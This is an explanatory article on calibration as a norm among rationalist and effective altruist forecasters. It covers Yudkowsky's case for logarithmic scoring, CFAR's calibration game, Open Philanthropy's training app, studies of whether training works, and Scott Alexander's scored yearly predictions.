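# Calibration as a norm among rationalist and effective altruist forecasters

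## What is calibration, and why did LessWrong writers treat it as a virtue?

Calibration is how closely the probabilities a person assigns to claims match how often those claims turn out to be true. Someone who makes fifty predictions at 80% is calibrated at that level if about forty of them come true. The person is overconfident if only thirty come true and underconfident if forty-eight do. The same test applies to ranges, so if a calibrated person gives "95% sure" ranges for the lengths of a hundred rivers, about 95 of them should contain the true length. Checking calibration takes many predictions, because a single 80% forecast is compatible with either outcome.

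Statisticians and weather forecasters had measured calibration for decades before a group of online writers made it a standard of personal conduct. Their central figure is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. From 2006 he wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias with the economist Robin Hanson, and in February 2009 he launched LessWrong, a forum about reasoning, decision-making and AI. His early essays, which readers call the Sequences, gave the forum much of its vocabulary. People in its community call themselves rationalists.

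Effective altruism is a neighbouring movement, named in 2011, whose members use evidence and calculation to decide how their money and careers can do the most good. The two groups overlap. In a 2014 survey of effective altruists, 31% had first heard of the movement through LessWrong. Members of both often state credences (degrees of belief expressed as probabilities) where other people would say "probably".

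### From clay to logarithms

Yudkowsky set out the mathematics in *A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* (2005), before LessWrong existed. He argues there that a scientific theory explains an outcome only if it gave that outcome a high probability in advance. To make this exact, he needs a way to grade probabilities, and he introduces calibration as part of that grading.

Yudkowsky begins with a light that flashes red, blue or green each time someone presses a button, and a player who has to predict the next flash. He asks the reader to picture probability as a lump of clay that the player divides among the three colours. The amount of clay is fixed, so putting more on blue leaves less for red or green, and a player can't predict both red at 75% and blue at 80%.

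Next, the player spreads a dollar of play money over the colours instead of clay, and an experimenter pays out real money according to the bet on the colour that flashes. The best way to bet depends on the payment formula. Suppose the experimenter pays the amount of the winning bet, and red comes up six times in ten, blue twice and green twice. A player who honestly reports those frequencies by betting 60, 20 and 20 cents averages 44 cents a round, while a player who puts the whole dollar on red averages 60 cents. Payment in proportion to the bet therefore makes exaggeration profitable, because someone who believes red has a 60% chance does best by saying 100%.

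A proper scoring rule takes the profit out of exaggerating. It is a way of scoring probabilities under which a forecaster expects the best score by stating their true credence. Yudkowsky's first candidate pays a dollar minus the squared error of the winning bet, so that a bet of 0.3 on the winning colour has an error of 0.7, a squared error of 0.49, and a payment of 51 cents. With two colours this works. If the first colour flashes with frequency f and the player bets p on it, the expected payment is

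f(1 − (1 − p)²) + (1 − f)(1 − p²),

which is highest when p = f.

The rule as he states it fails with three colours, which is a slip in the essay. In the 60/20/20 case, an honest player averages 64.8 cents, while a player who shades the bets to about 71, 14 and 14 cents averages 65.7. Counting the squared errors on the losing colours as well fixes this and gives the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. For yes-or-no predictions, forecasters usually compute it as the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. Full certainty in the right answer scores 0, full certainty in the wrong one scores 1, and always saying 50% scores 0.25.

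Yudkowsky sets squared errors aside in any case, because he wants a further property. Suppose a player gives green 60% on the first press and, should green come up, gives blue 25% on the second. The player has then also given the sequence green-then-blue a probability of 0.60 × 0.25, or 15%. The experimenter could score the two predictions separately and add the results, or score the single 15% prediction. The beliefs are the same in both cases, so Yudkowsky requires the same total. In symbols, the score S has to satisfy

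S(xy) = S(x) + S(y).

The only continuous functions that turn multiplication into addition like this are multiples of the logarithm. The score is therefore the logarithm of the probability the player gave to what happened. In base 2, which measures the score in bits, 60% scores −0.74 and 25% scores −2, and their sum, −2.74, is the score for 15%. Brier scores do not add up this way. Two separate 50% predictions that both come true score 0.25 each, or 0.50 together, whereas one 25% prediction that both will come true scores 0.5625.

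The logarithmic score is also proper, since f log p + (1 − f) log(1 − p) peaks at p = f. The best possible score is zero, and all others are negative.

Nothing obliges a statistician to accept the requirement about joint and separate predictions. Someone who is content to score each question by itself can do without it. But there is another route to the same formula. Yudkowsky's experimenter looks only at the bet on the winning colour and ignores how the player divided the rest, a feature that statisticians call locality. *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014) cites a result that José Bernardo published in 1979: with more than two possible outcomes, the logarithmic score is essentially the only proper rule that is local in this sense. (This is also why the squared-error payment broke down at three colours.)

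Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, points out that two proper scoring rules can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently, and recommends that evaluators always include the logarithmic score.

### Ten questions

By Yudkowsky's standard, a person should say they are 98% confident only if they could answer a hundred independent questions of the same difficulty and be wrong about twice. Someone who says 98% a thousand times and is wrong only five times is also poorly calibrated by the same standard, and should have said 99.5%.

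A person who knows nothing can cheat by answering 50% to every yes-or-no question, which makes them perfectly calibrated. On ten questions, they give 50% to each of the twenty possible answers, and exactly ten of those answers must be true.

Yudkowsky compares this person with one who makes an effort, gives 90% to a favoured answer on each of the ten questions, and gets eight right. The second person is overconfident, but gave the actual run of answers a probability of 0.9⁸ × 0.1², or about 0.004. That is more than four times the first person's probability of (½)¹⁰, or 1/1024. If the second person had said 80% throughout, the figure would have been about 0.007 (Yudkowsky rounds it down to 0.006). The table also gives the two scores and includes a case he does not work out, in which a person says 99% and gets eight right.

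| Answers | Probability given to the actual outcome | Logarithmic score, in bits | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on every question | 0.001 | −10.0 | 0.25 |
| 90% each, eight right | 0.004 | −7.9 | 0.17 |
| 80% each, eight right | 0.007 | −7.2 | 0.16 |
| 99% each, eight right | 0.0001 | −13.4 | 0.20 |
| 99% each, ten right | 0.90 | −0.15 | 0.0001 |

Unlike the coin-flipper, the overconfident person has discrimination (some writers call it resolution), the ability to give high probabilities to what turns out true and low ones to what turns out false. The Brier and logarithmic scores both depend on calibration and discrimination together, but the logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. The person who says 99% and gets eight right therefore does better than the coin-flipper by the Brier score but worse by the logarithmic score.

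Of the two components, calibration is much easier to fix. Yudkowsky imagines a person who says "a million to one" on every question and is right 90 times in 100. Someone who knows this can make the calibration perfect by replacing each "million to one" with "nine to one". Getting 95 answers right instead of 90 would take better evidence or more skill in using it, and Yudkowsky quotes the psychologist J. Frank Yates and his colleagues making the same point. The fix assumes that someone has kept a record of the earlier answers and that the error rate will hold for the next batch. Still, calibration is a natural target for training because people can correct it with arithmetic. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a workshop organisation that grew out of LessWrong, later built a game to train it.

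### From a score to a virtue

Yudkowsky's 2005 essay already turns the score into a moral standard, as a joke. He invents a religion called "Bayesianity", after Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. At the Final Judgment, the mathematician Laplace multiplies the probabilities that a believer gave to everything that happened in their life. The believer's only duty is to make that product as large as possible.

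Underconfidence lowers a believer's product in this religion. A believer who gives each sunrise 99.9% loses about 30% of the product every year, even if the sun always rises. At 99.999%, the loss over seventy years is only about 23%. But a believer who says 100% and is wrong even once ends with a product of zero. The only good policy is to work out how strongly one expects the sunrise and report that number without adjusting it for boldness or humility. Yudkowsky also points out a flaw in his religion. Since each uncertain event can only lower the product, a believer could do well by avoiding everything they might not know.

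His later essays are also even-handed, but without the joke. "Twelve Virtues of Rationality" (2006), a short, solemn text that rationalists often quote, does not list calibration by name, but its eighth virtue, humility, and its tenth, precision, cover much of the same ground. To be humble, according to the passage reproduced on LessWrong's *Humility* page, is "to take specific actions in anticipation of your own errors"; someone who admits to being fallible but does nothing about it is boasting. Precision means making narrow claims, which face a stricter test, and letting each piece of evidence move a belief by exactly the right amount.

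In "The Proper Use of Humility" (1 December 2006), Yudkowsky distinguished scientific humility from social modesty. His example of social modesty is a student who, when advised to study harder, says it wouldn't help because they aren't one of the smart kids, which is a remark about rank. A person practising scientific humility would double-check their calculations even if they were alone in a spacesuit light years from Earth.

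*The Sin of Underconfidence* (20 April 2009) warned that people who learn about a bias sometimes overcorrect for it, so someone who has read a hundred experiments on overconfidence may become underconfident. Yudkowsky counted underconfidence among the three great besetting sins of rationalists. It makes people miss opportunities, and it tends to persist because those who avoid hard things get no evidence that they could have done them. He recommended testing the doubt whenever that is easy to do.

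Yudkowsky says openly that he is using the word in a broader sense than probabilities and their outcomes. LessWrong's *Underconfidence* page likewise defines the fault as being more uncertain than one's prior beliefs and evidence justify, without mentioning a tally of predictions and results. Such a tally can show that a person's 70% predictions come true 90% of the time, but not that the person ought to have applied for a harder job. Using the same word for both gives the essay's advice about ambition some of the authority of the measurable fault. The advice may be good, but it rests on different grounds.

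The same theme runs through the essays of autumn 2017 that make up Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria*, beginning with "Inadequacy and Modesty" on 28 October. They criticise what he calls modest epistemology, the view that people should distrust their own reasoning when it conflicts with that of experts or the majority, because most people who think themselves the exception are mistaken. In *Against Modest Epistemology* (14 November 2017) he objects that this view, applied strictly, would require an atheist to move towards belief in God, since most people believe. An atheist who refuses is using their own judgement about when to defer, which modest epistemology was supposed to rule out.

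He instead recommends something close to calibration applied to people. A reasoner should estimate how reliable each person is, themselves included, watch what happens, and revise the estimate when someone turns out to be right more often than expected. For example, he once spent about two months writing a lesson on sunk costs for LessWrong meetups, while his colleague Anna Salamon urged him to improvise one and see what happened. When the script failed, he concluded that his judgement about whose thinking to trust was no better than hers, and became slower to disagree with her.

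A defender of modesty can answer the argument about God by holding that deference is right for some kinds of question and some kinds of people, and that they need not defer about the rule itself. Yudkowsky's argument is strong against a universal rule but much weaker against a limited one. His evidence that underconfidence is common is also thin. He reports that about 90% of his advice in person is to be less underconfident and perhaps 10% is to be less overconfident, but this is one man's impression of the people who talk to him. Some of his critics on the forum still accepted part of the point. The contributor multifoliaterose, in *The Importance of Self-Doubt*, granted that people who dwell too much on human fallibility can stop trying to improve, and so remain as fallible as they believed.

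### Calibration as honesty

The moral case for calibration also rests on honesty towards listeners. In *Say It Loud* (19 September 2008) Yudkowsky contrasts two speakers. One says that the sky, if it exists, might or might not have a colour, and that he feels inclined to call it green. The other says, "70% probability the sky is green." The second speaker sounds more arrogant, but only he tells the listener how unsure he is. Vague speech also lets each listener think the speaker agrees with them, and Yudkowsky calls it dishonest to exploit this deliberately. In a 2015 note he also calls it dishonest to act more confident than one is.

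Listeners can take a stated probability at face value only if the speaker is well calibrated. Suppose a doctor tells a patient that a diagnosis is 90% certain. The patient cannot check the reasoning and has to decide how much to rely on that number. If the doctor's 90% diagnoses are right 70% of the time, the patient will rely on this one too much and may skip a second test. If they are right 99% of the time, the patient may pay for a test that was hardly needed. One reason LessWrong contributors give for valuing calibration separately from accuracy is that it helps listeners avoid such mistakes. They also cite its use in making good bets and knowing which information is worth acquiring.

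A forecaster can be sincere and still poorly calibrated. A proper scoring rule rewards sincerity because forecasters do best by reporting the credence they actually hold. Calibration also requires those credences to match how often the predicted events happen. An overconfident doctor is not lying. It is fair to call the doctor dishonest only if they could have compared past diagnoses with their outcomes and chose not to, or if they knew the results of that comparison and kept saying 90%.

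The LessWrong contributors also say that calibrated numbers help other people if those people know the speaker is calibrated. Even a badly calibrated speaker is useful to someone who has seen their record, since the listener can hear "90%" and think "80%". A stranger can't make that correction. Critics have since disputed how well calibrated Yudkowsky's own predictions are.

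## How do the CFAR game and the Open Philanthropy app train calibration, and does it work?

In calibration training, a person usually answers many questions, gives a probability with each answer, and then learns how often they were right at each level of confidence. Someone whose 80% answers are right 65% of the time can start saying 65% when they feel as sure as they used to when they said 80%. CFAR turned this exercise into a computer game in 2012. Open Philanthropy, a large funder linked to effective altruism and now called Coefficient Giving, later paid for a more extensive version.

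### The Credence Calibration Game

The mathematician Andrew Critch built CFAR's game with Alexei Andreev and Zachary Alethia. In each round the player sees a question with two possible answers, such as which of two billionaires was richer in 2011. The player picks one and states a credence of 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 or 99%. The score is

100 × (1 + log₂ p),

where p is the probability the player gave to the true answer. This is Yudkowsky's logarithmic score, shifted so that saying 50% earns nothing and multiplied by 100 to give rounder numbers. A player who says 80% and is right gets 100 × (1 − 0.32), or 68 points. A player who says 80% and is wrong gave the true answer only 20%, and since log₂ 0.2 is −2.32, they lose 132 points.

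In *The Credence Calibration Game, by CFAR*, Critch calculates how a player who knows enough to get 70% of the questions right would score. The last column gives that player's average score per question.

| Stated credence | Points if right | Points if wrong | Average if right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | +26 | −32 | +9 |
| 70% | +49 | −74 | +12 |
| 80% | +68 | −132 | +8 |
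| 90% | +85 | −232 | −10 |
| 99% | +99 | −564 | −100 |

With the same knowledge, the player gains an average of 12 points by saying 70% and loses an average of 10 by saying 90%. Knowing more also raises the score.

Critch compares this with simpler rules that fail. One sets equal gains and losses, with 10 points at stake at 60%, 20 at 70% and so on. This rewards exaggeration, as the proportional payment in Yudkowsky's example did. Critch also considers doubling the losses and says that the best strategy is then to be very slightly dishonest, but the distortion is larger than that. A player who is 70% sure expects 2 points from answering 70% and about 5 from answering 99%, while anyone less than two-thirds sure does best by answering 50%.

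The designers drew the questions from existing lists so that players would think about the facts rather than the quiz-writer's intentions. They avoided true-or-false questions because most random statements are false, and a set in which half were true might train people to believe too readily. Many questions are deliberately hard. A player who feels they have no idea about sport can sometimes use geography or history to get 60% or 70% of the answers right, and the game gives them practice at noticing this.

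CFAR used the game in its workshops, where people also bet against each other. *Bay Area II*, a participant's account of a 2016 workshop for about thirty AI researchers, describes a group version called Calibration Market. Someone announces a proposition and an opening probability, and players take turns replacing the current probability with their own. When the answer is known, players gain points for each bet that improved on the previous probability and lose points for each that made it worse. Each bet scores 100 × log₂(p/q), where p is the probability it gave to the correct answer and q is the probability that answer had before the bet. Suppose the opening probability is 50% and Ann moves it to 80%. She gains 68 points if the proposition is true and loses 132 if it is false, as in the computer game. If Ben then moves it to 90%, he gains 17 if the proposition is true and loses 100 if it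 is false.

A player making a single bet gets the best expected score by stating their true credence, whatever the previous player said. That guarantee is weaker for someone who plans to bet again and might gain by misleading the others first. Many of the propositions were also about the players themselves, such as whether a randomly chosen participant would say a certain thing when prompted, and players can influence the outcomes.

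Another workshop game, Bid/At, rewards players for hiding their estimates. They trade contracts that pay out an unknown quantity. For example, a contract on the number of people at breakfast pays 27 credits if 27 turn up. Someone who expects 27 wants to buy at 20, so they have good reason not to reveal what they expect. The game still rewards accurate beliefs, but it gives no practice in reporting them honestly.

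### An app for grantmakers

Open Philanthropy became interested in calibration training because its staff base grant decisions on uncertain judgments, which they often express as probabilities. *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts* (Muehlhauser, 2016) gives as examples a 20% chance that a criminal justice campaign would succeed and a 10% chance that a particular technology would arrive within twenty years. Luke Muehlhauser, who was responsible for improving the organisation's forecasting, had practised with an online calibration game and then attended a webinar by Hubbard Decision Research, which sells calibration training. Two other participants began grossly overconfident and were perfectly calibrated on the last set of questions. Muehlhauser found this inspiring because few general mental skills seem to improve so much in a few hours. He announced in the same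 post that Open Philanthropy was paying developers to build a training app for its staff and the public.

The result was "Calibrate Your Judgment", released in 2018. Spencer Greenberg, who runs the website Clearer Thinking, led its development. The app has thousands of questions on trivia, simple arithmetic and politics, and some that ask the user to judge a correlation from a scatter plot. Users get a score after every answer and can see a chart of how often they are right at each level of confidence. Open Philanthropy expected many people to find it the most useful free calibration training available, but said that a bigger investment could produce a more engaging one. After complaints, the developers removed hundreds of confusing or badly formed questions from the part that trains users to estimate ranges. Such questions are especially harmful there, because a user who misreads one may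 mistake the miss for overconfidence. Effective altruists have since used the app in teaching, including in *Increasing the accuracy of our judgments*, an exercise on the movement's forum.

### Scores that users can understand

Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, argues that a training app's scoring rule should do more than give honest answers the best expected score, a property called properness. It should also let users see at a glance whether they did well. In his tests, people were confused when they lost points for a right answer or gained them for a wrong one, and they expected zero points for admitting total ignorance. He also argues that one disastrous answer shouldn't wipe out hours of good ones, because beginners give disastrous answers and need to be able to recover.

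For questions with right and wrong answers, his "Practical" rule has all these properties and is still proper. It starts from the logarithmic score and subtracts what a random guesser would have earned with the same result. It then scales the points so that a correct answer at 99%, the highest confidence the app allows, earns 10. On a question with two options, a correct answer at 80% earns 6.9 points and a wrong one loses 13.4. These are the CFAR game's scores divided by about 9.9, so the two tools use the same rule on such questions. The scores differ when there are more options. With four, the guesser's probability is 25%, so a correct answer at 80% earns 8.5 points and a wrong one loses 9.6.

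Ranges are harder to score. Suppose the user has to give a range that they are 90% sure contains the year of Shakespeare's birth. A simple proper scoring rule subtracts points for the width of the range, and many more points if the true year falls outside it, in proportion to how far outside it falls. Greenberg found several problems with using this rule for teaching. Users can lose points even when their range contains the true year. Users who admit ignorance by giving an enormous range receive an enormous penalty. The score is also the same whether the true year falls in the middle of the range or at its edge.

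His "Distance" rule gives up properness to fix these problems. If the range contains the answer, the score is

10 × 4ab/w² × 1/(1 + w/100),

where w is the width of the range and a and b are the distances from the answer to its two ends. The middle factor is 1 when the answer is exactly central and falls to 0 at the edges. The last factor shrinks as the range widens. Shakespeare was born in 1564, so a range of 1550 to 1590 earns about 6.5 points, 1500 to 1600 earns 4.6, and 1000 to 2000 earns 0.9. If the answer lies outside a 90% range, the user loses roughly 20 points for every hundred years of error, down to a floor of −57. (The app also stretches each range very slightly, so that an answer exactly on the boundary earns something.) For quantities such as the number of trees in the United States, the "Order of magnitude" rule uses the same formula with ratios in place of distances.

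Greenberg regrets the loss of properness, but he doesn't say which way his rule pushes people. If a user's uncertainty about a date follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten years, their honest 90% range is about 16 years either side of their best guess, and it earns 5.1 points on average. A range of 25 years either side earns 5.6, although it would contain the answer about 99% of the time. A user who learns to maximise the score will therefore give ranges that are too wide for 90% confidence. Most people start with ranges that are far too narrow, so the rule helps at first, but it still rewards them for widening their ranges once they are calibrated. For users who want calibration, the chart is a better guide than the points.

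### Does practice help?

The classic test of calibration training, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's *Training for calibration* (1980), predates all of these tools. Participants completed eleven sessions of 200 judgments each and received detailed feedback after every session. Their calibration improved considerably, and nearly all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions showed the same pattern. This suggests that a short course may be enough, but also that people were learning something simple, such as to lower all their numbers. About a third of the participants used probabilities well on some tasks before any training.

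Doug Hubbard reports more striking results from commercial training. He says that his company, whose webinar Muehlhauser attended, has trained over a thousand people since 2001, and that 80% of them reach perfect calibration on trivia within a few hours. The company sells the training and collected the data itself. According to Muehlhauser, Hubbard also says that the training predicts better real-world forecasting, citing his own data and at least one controlled trial, which was not randomised.

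In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel (2024) independently tested Hubbard's course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. The course takes three to four hours. In one exercise, trainees imagine they can win $1,000 either by having the right answer or by spinning a wheel with a chance of winning equal to their stated confidence. If they prefer the wheel, their confidence is too high. Trainees also assume their answer is wrong and think of reasons why. Before and after the course, the analysts judged true-or-false statements about city populations and gave 90% ranges for the populations of other cities.

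After the course, the analysts were much less overconfident on the ranges, but even more underconfident on the true-or-false statements than they had been at the start. Averaged over both tasks, their overconfidence fell from 21 percentage points to 1. That average is close to zero because opposite errors cancelled out, as the analysts were still more than ten points overconfident on the ranges and more than ten points underconfident on the statements. Analysts who improved on one task were no more likely to improve on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly made people less confident, and did not make them better at telling when confidence was justified.

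There was no untrained comparison group, but the explanation fits the content of the course, which repeatedly warns about overconfidence and says little about underconfidence. Clearer Thinking gives similar advice in Muir (2019), which suggests that beginners cut their gut feeling of confidence by 5 to 15%. This is reasonable for the average beginner on hard questions, but people tend to be underconfident on easy ones. Earlier research by Mandel and a colleague had also found intelligence analysts underconfident in over 2,000 real forecasts. General training against overconfidence could make such analysts' calibration worse.

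*Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025) directly tested the scoring rule in Greenberg's app. In two experiments, with 610 and 871 people, participants said which of two cities was larger and how sure they were. One group received no feedback, and another learned whether each answer was right. A third group also saw their Practical score after each answer and, after each block of questions, whether they had been over- or underconfident overall. Neither kind of feedback improved calibration. The CFAR game's rule is the same as the Practical rule on two-choice questions, so the result counts against both. It doesn't settle whether the app as a whole works, since the app has more varied questions and people can use it for many hours. But the feedback in these experiments was close to what the app's users see, and other experiments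 have found that this general kind of feedback works. For instance, *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) found that feedback on performance reduced overconfidence.

### From trivia to forecasts

The value of calibration training depends on whether the skill carries over from practice questions, such as comparisons of billionaires, to questions about grants, elections or new technologies.

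Critch gives the best argument that calibration practice on trivia should carry over to other predictions. An election happens only once, so nobody can practise on it, but the feelings people use to judge how far to trust themselves recur. For example, someone who says they are 70% sure might be right 80% of the time when nervous but only 40% of the time when relaxed. If they learn from trivia how their nervousness relates to their accuracy, they might apply the lesson to anything else that makes them nervous. Critch presents this as a hope and invites social scientists to test it.

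The argument holds only if the same feeling is equally informative in different subjects, which may not be true. A sense of familiarity is a useful clue to which of two cities is larger, because people hear more about large cities. But familiarity with a political candidate may reflect only which newspapers a person reads. LessWrong users have raised similar doubts. One who had trained a moderate amount thought the game was fun enough for an hour or two, but worth serious effort only if the skill transferred or a person's job required constant probability judgments. Another asked whether the training teaches people to judge how much evidence they have, or only to translate a feeling into a number. Learning to translate feelings into numbers is still useful, but it can't help much when the feeling is wrong.

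Evidence on transfer is mixed. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found modest improvement on several related tasks and none on two others. Kelly and Mandel's analysts did not carry their gains from one kind of question to another, even on the same subject. The most encouraging result is from *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, 2023), in which 153 business students made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of general training in the more challenging version of an app modestly reduced overconfidence and improved both calibration and Brier scores. The students had no instructor and were forecasting events that had not yet happened. But the comparison relied on matching similar students after the fact, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the result a proof of concept that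 needs further testing.

Two other successes involved more than trivia. Royal Dutch Shell trained its geologists on cases from its own archives, asking for the probability of oil at each site before revealing what the drillers had found, and the geologists reportedly became well calibrated about new sites. In a large forecasting tournament on world events, the organisers gave some participants, chosen at random, up to an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning, such as starting from how often similar events happen. Muehlhauser describes the gain in accuracy as noticeable. The geologists practised on the kind of judgment they made at work. Weather forecasters and experienced bridge players, who are famously well calibrated, also get quick feedback on what they are trying to predict. Someone who wants to make good forecasts about grants would probably do better to score old forecasts about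 grants than to answer more trivia questions.

### How calibrated are LessWrong's members?

The LessWrong community prized calibration, and its annual surveys tested whether members were well calibrated. Nearly 1,200 people took the 2012 survey, which asked them to guess the year of Thomas Bayes's birth and estimate their chances of being within twenty years of it. Those who put their chances at around 50% were right 17% of the time. Members who had been around for two years and had earned a fair number of upvotes did no better. Scott Alexander, the blogger who ran the survey, called the results atrocious.

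A single question is a poor test of calibration, even if twelve hundred people answer it, because people who share a mistaken assumption don't make independent errors. Bayes was born in 1701, and anyone who assumed that his ideas were more modern would have guessed too late a year.

*2014 Survey Results* reports a survey with 1,503 respondents and ten calibration questions. Alexander looked at the questions one at a time and found people badly underconfident on the easy ones and badly overconfident on the hard ones. Another member pointed out that even a perfectly calibrated group would show this pattern. If a coin lands heads 80% of the time, someone who always predicts heads with 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but they would seem underconfident if we counted only the flips that came up heads and wildly overconfident if we counted only the tails. Sorting questions by how many people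 got them right has much the same effect.

A third member therefore took the 1,141 people who had answered all ten questions properly and compared how many each person expected to get right with how many they got right.

| Group | People | Expected correct, out of 10 | Actually correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,141 | 4.79 | 4.40 |
| Had read the Sequences | 357 | 4.69 | 4.46 |
| Had attended a CFAR workshop | 91 | 4.42 | 4.27 |
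| Had over 1,000 points on the forum | 127 | 4.98 | 4.83 |
| Had high intelligence or college admission test scores | 260 | 5.14 | 4.99 |

The average member was overconfident by about four percentage points, which is small compared with results in the research literature. Errors can cancel out in an average, as they did for the Canadian analysts, so the same member also checked whether answers given higher credences were right more often, and found that an answer given ten points more credence was about nine points more likely to be right.

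CFAR's alumni were less overconfident than other respondents, but so were people with high test scores who may never have attended a workshop, so the survey can't separate the effect of CFAR's teaching from differences in who signs up. The gap between alumni and the rest is also only about a quarter of a question out of ten, small enough for one unusual question to matter. On the question about the bestselling video game, 7% of people were right but average confidence was 22%, which alone adds 0.15 of a question to average overconfidence.

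Answers to ten trivia questions are weak evidence of how well calibrated members are about their firmest beliefs. The same survey asked for the probability that there is intelligent life elsewhere in our galaxy. About 80 people were at least 99.9% sure that there is, and about 170 were at least 99.9% sure that there isn't. If both groups were well calibrated, we would expect at most 0.25 wrong answers among these 250 people, but at least about 80 must be wrong because the two groups gave opposite answers. The game and the app both stop at 99%, so neither gives practice at this level. Greenberg chose that limit partly because learning to be calibrated about one-in-a-thousand events would take an unrealistic number of questions.

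## What did Scott Alexander and Open Philanthropy learn by scoring their own predictions?

People who score their real predictions can measure their calibration directly, without assuming that a skill learned on trivia will carry over. Starting in 2014, Scott Alexander published a list of predictions each year on his blog, Slate Star Codex (later Astral Codex Ten), and scored them after the year ended. Open Philanthropy's staff similarly made and scored predictions about the grants they recommended. The economist Bryan Caplan praised Alexander's reports on Econlib in 2017, writing that "this intensity of scrupulous rationality does approach the divine."

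### Alexander's yearly reports

Alexander gave each prediction a probability, usually a multiple of ten. His list for 2020 has 100 entries, including that Donald Trump would be re-elected (50%) and that Alexander would do push-ups regularly (60%). To group the predictions by probability, he turned every one below 50% into its opposite, so a 10% chance of fewer than 100,000 coronavirus deaths in the United States became a 90% chance of 100,000 or more. He threw out predictions that he couldn't judge and counted how many in each group had come true.

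In *2020 Predictions*, Scott Alexander reported that 8 of his 16 predictions at 60% confidence came true (a calibrated forecaster would expect 9.6), as did 15 of 21 at 70% (14.7 expected), 14 of 22 at 80% (17.6 expected), and 16 of 19 at 90% (17.1 expected). He concluded that he had been overconfident at every level except 70%.

He also got only 2 of 9 right at 50%, but that score depends on wording. If he had phrased all nine predictions the other way round, he would have got 7 of 9 with the same beliefs. In his report on 2019 (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2020), he asked readers to stop complaining that 50% predictions are meaningless. He agreed that they are, but said some things seemed to him equally likely to happen or not.

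Alexander's worst other result was at 80%, where he got 3.6 fewer hits than expected. If the 22 predictions were independent, the standard deviation of the number of hits would be √(22 × 0.8 × 0.2), or 1.88, so he was about 1.9 standard deviations below expectation. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would do that badly about 6% of the time. Since Alexander checks several groups every year, he should expect a result like this occasionally by chance.

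The predictions were not independent, either. Alexander traced most of his misses to two errors. He expected coronavirus lockdowns to end much sooner than they did, and he didn't foresee a dispute with the *New York Times* that led him to take down his blog. When one mistake can make several predictions wrong, the total varies more by chance. If the average correlation between hits were just 0.1, the standard deviation would rise from 1.9 to 3.3, and his shortfall would shrink to 1.1 standard deviations.

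Alexander considered whether the strangeness of 2020 excused his overconfidence that year. At first he thought not, because a calibrated person allows for surprises. But he then pointed out that someone who can't predict which years will be strange should look slightly underconfident in normal years and clearly overconfident in strange ones. He estimated that he was 4% underconfident in 2019 and about 10% overconfident in 2020. This reasoning could excuse any bad year, so it needs checking against a longer record. The table adds the results for 2016, which a reader quoted on Econlib, and those from *Grading My 2021 Predictions*.

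| Stated credence | 2016 | 2020 | 2021 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12 of 21 | 8 of 16 | 11 of 22 | 31 of 59 (53%) |
| 70% | 13 of 16 | 15 of 21 | 20 of 26 | 48 of 63 (76%) |
| 80% | 13 of 16 | 14 of 22 | 20 of 23 | 47 of 61 (77%) |
| 90% | 16 of 17 | 16 of 19 | 10 of 11 | 42 of 47 (89%) |

If Alexander were well calibrated, about 171 of his 230 predictions over these three years should have come true, and 168 did. His 60% predictions came true slightly less than 60% of the time, but chance could easily explain the difference.

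Alexander's results from single years misled him about how to adjust his confidence. After 2016 he thought he was probably a little underconfident at middling probabilities, because 2014 and 2015 had looked similar, according to a passage reproduced in *Prediction calibration doing it right* (2017). One of Caplan's readers suggested that he raise his confidence by 5 to 10 percent across the board. If he had still been following that advice in 2020, his worst year, his results would have been even worse. By 2021 he said he saw no consistent pattern and would not change much.

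In 2020, Alexander found that he overestimated how likely his friends' relationships were to last, though he was fairly well calibrated about his own, and that he was bad at predicting what he would buy. These samples are small too, but they show which kinds of judgment he should distrust, which a single chart of all his predictions can't do.

### Mowshowitz's objection

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who used to bet and trade for a living, reviews Alexander's predictions most years. He thinks calibration is worth checking, and that people who are badly calibrated should not expect others to take their probabilities seriously. But he considers it a small part of predicting well, especially when forecasters write their own questions. A forecaster can fill the 75% group with equal numbers of certainties and coin flips, and about 75% will come true. They might even do this by accident if they don't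 notice which predictions were certain.

Mowshowitz took one example from Alexander's list for 2019, which gave Kamala Harris, Bernie Sanders, Joe Biden and Beto O'Rourke a 20% chance each of leading the Democratic presidential field at the end of the year. Each of these counts as an 80% prediction that the candidate would not lead, so if any one of the four led, Alexander would be right about the other three, which is close to perfect calibration. Mowshowitz objected that Biden, a former vice-president, and O'Rourke, a congressman who had just lost a Senate race, were not equally likely to lead. This mistake is a failure of discrimination, which a calibration chart doesn't show.

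Where a prediction market exists, Mowshowitz prefers to compare forecasts with its prices. People in these markets trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price of a contract that pays a dollar is roughly a probability. One of his stricter tests has the forecaster make two trades of the same size, one at the market's price and one at their own. Suppose the market's price is 50 cents and the forecaster's estimate is 60%. The forecaster buys one contract at 50 cents and another at 60, and makes money on average only if the true probability is above 55%, which is closer to their estimate than to the market's. A forecaster who is right that the market's price is too low can therefore still fail the test.

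Alexander replied that he agreed with the criticisms of calibration, but that it was one of the few tests that work for the predictions he most needs to make, which have no market. For example, in early 2020 there was no real market on whether the coronavirus would become a pandemic, and there will never be one on whether he would be happier if he quit his job. He also doubted that Mowshowitz could judge the reasoning behind old predictions without letting the outcomes sway him.

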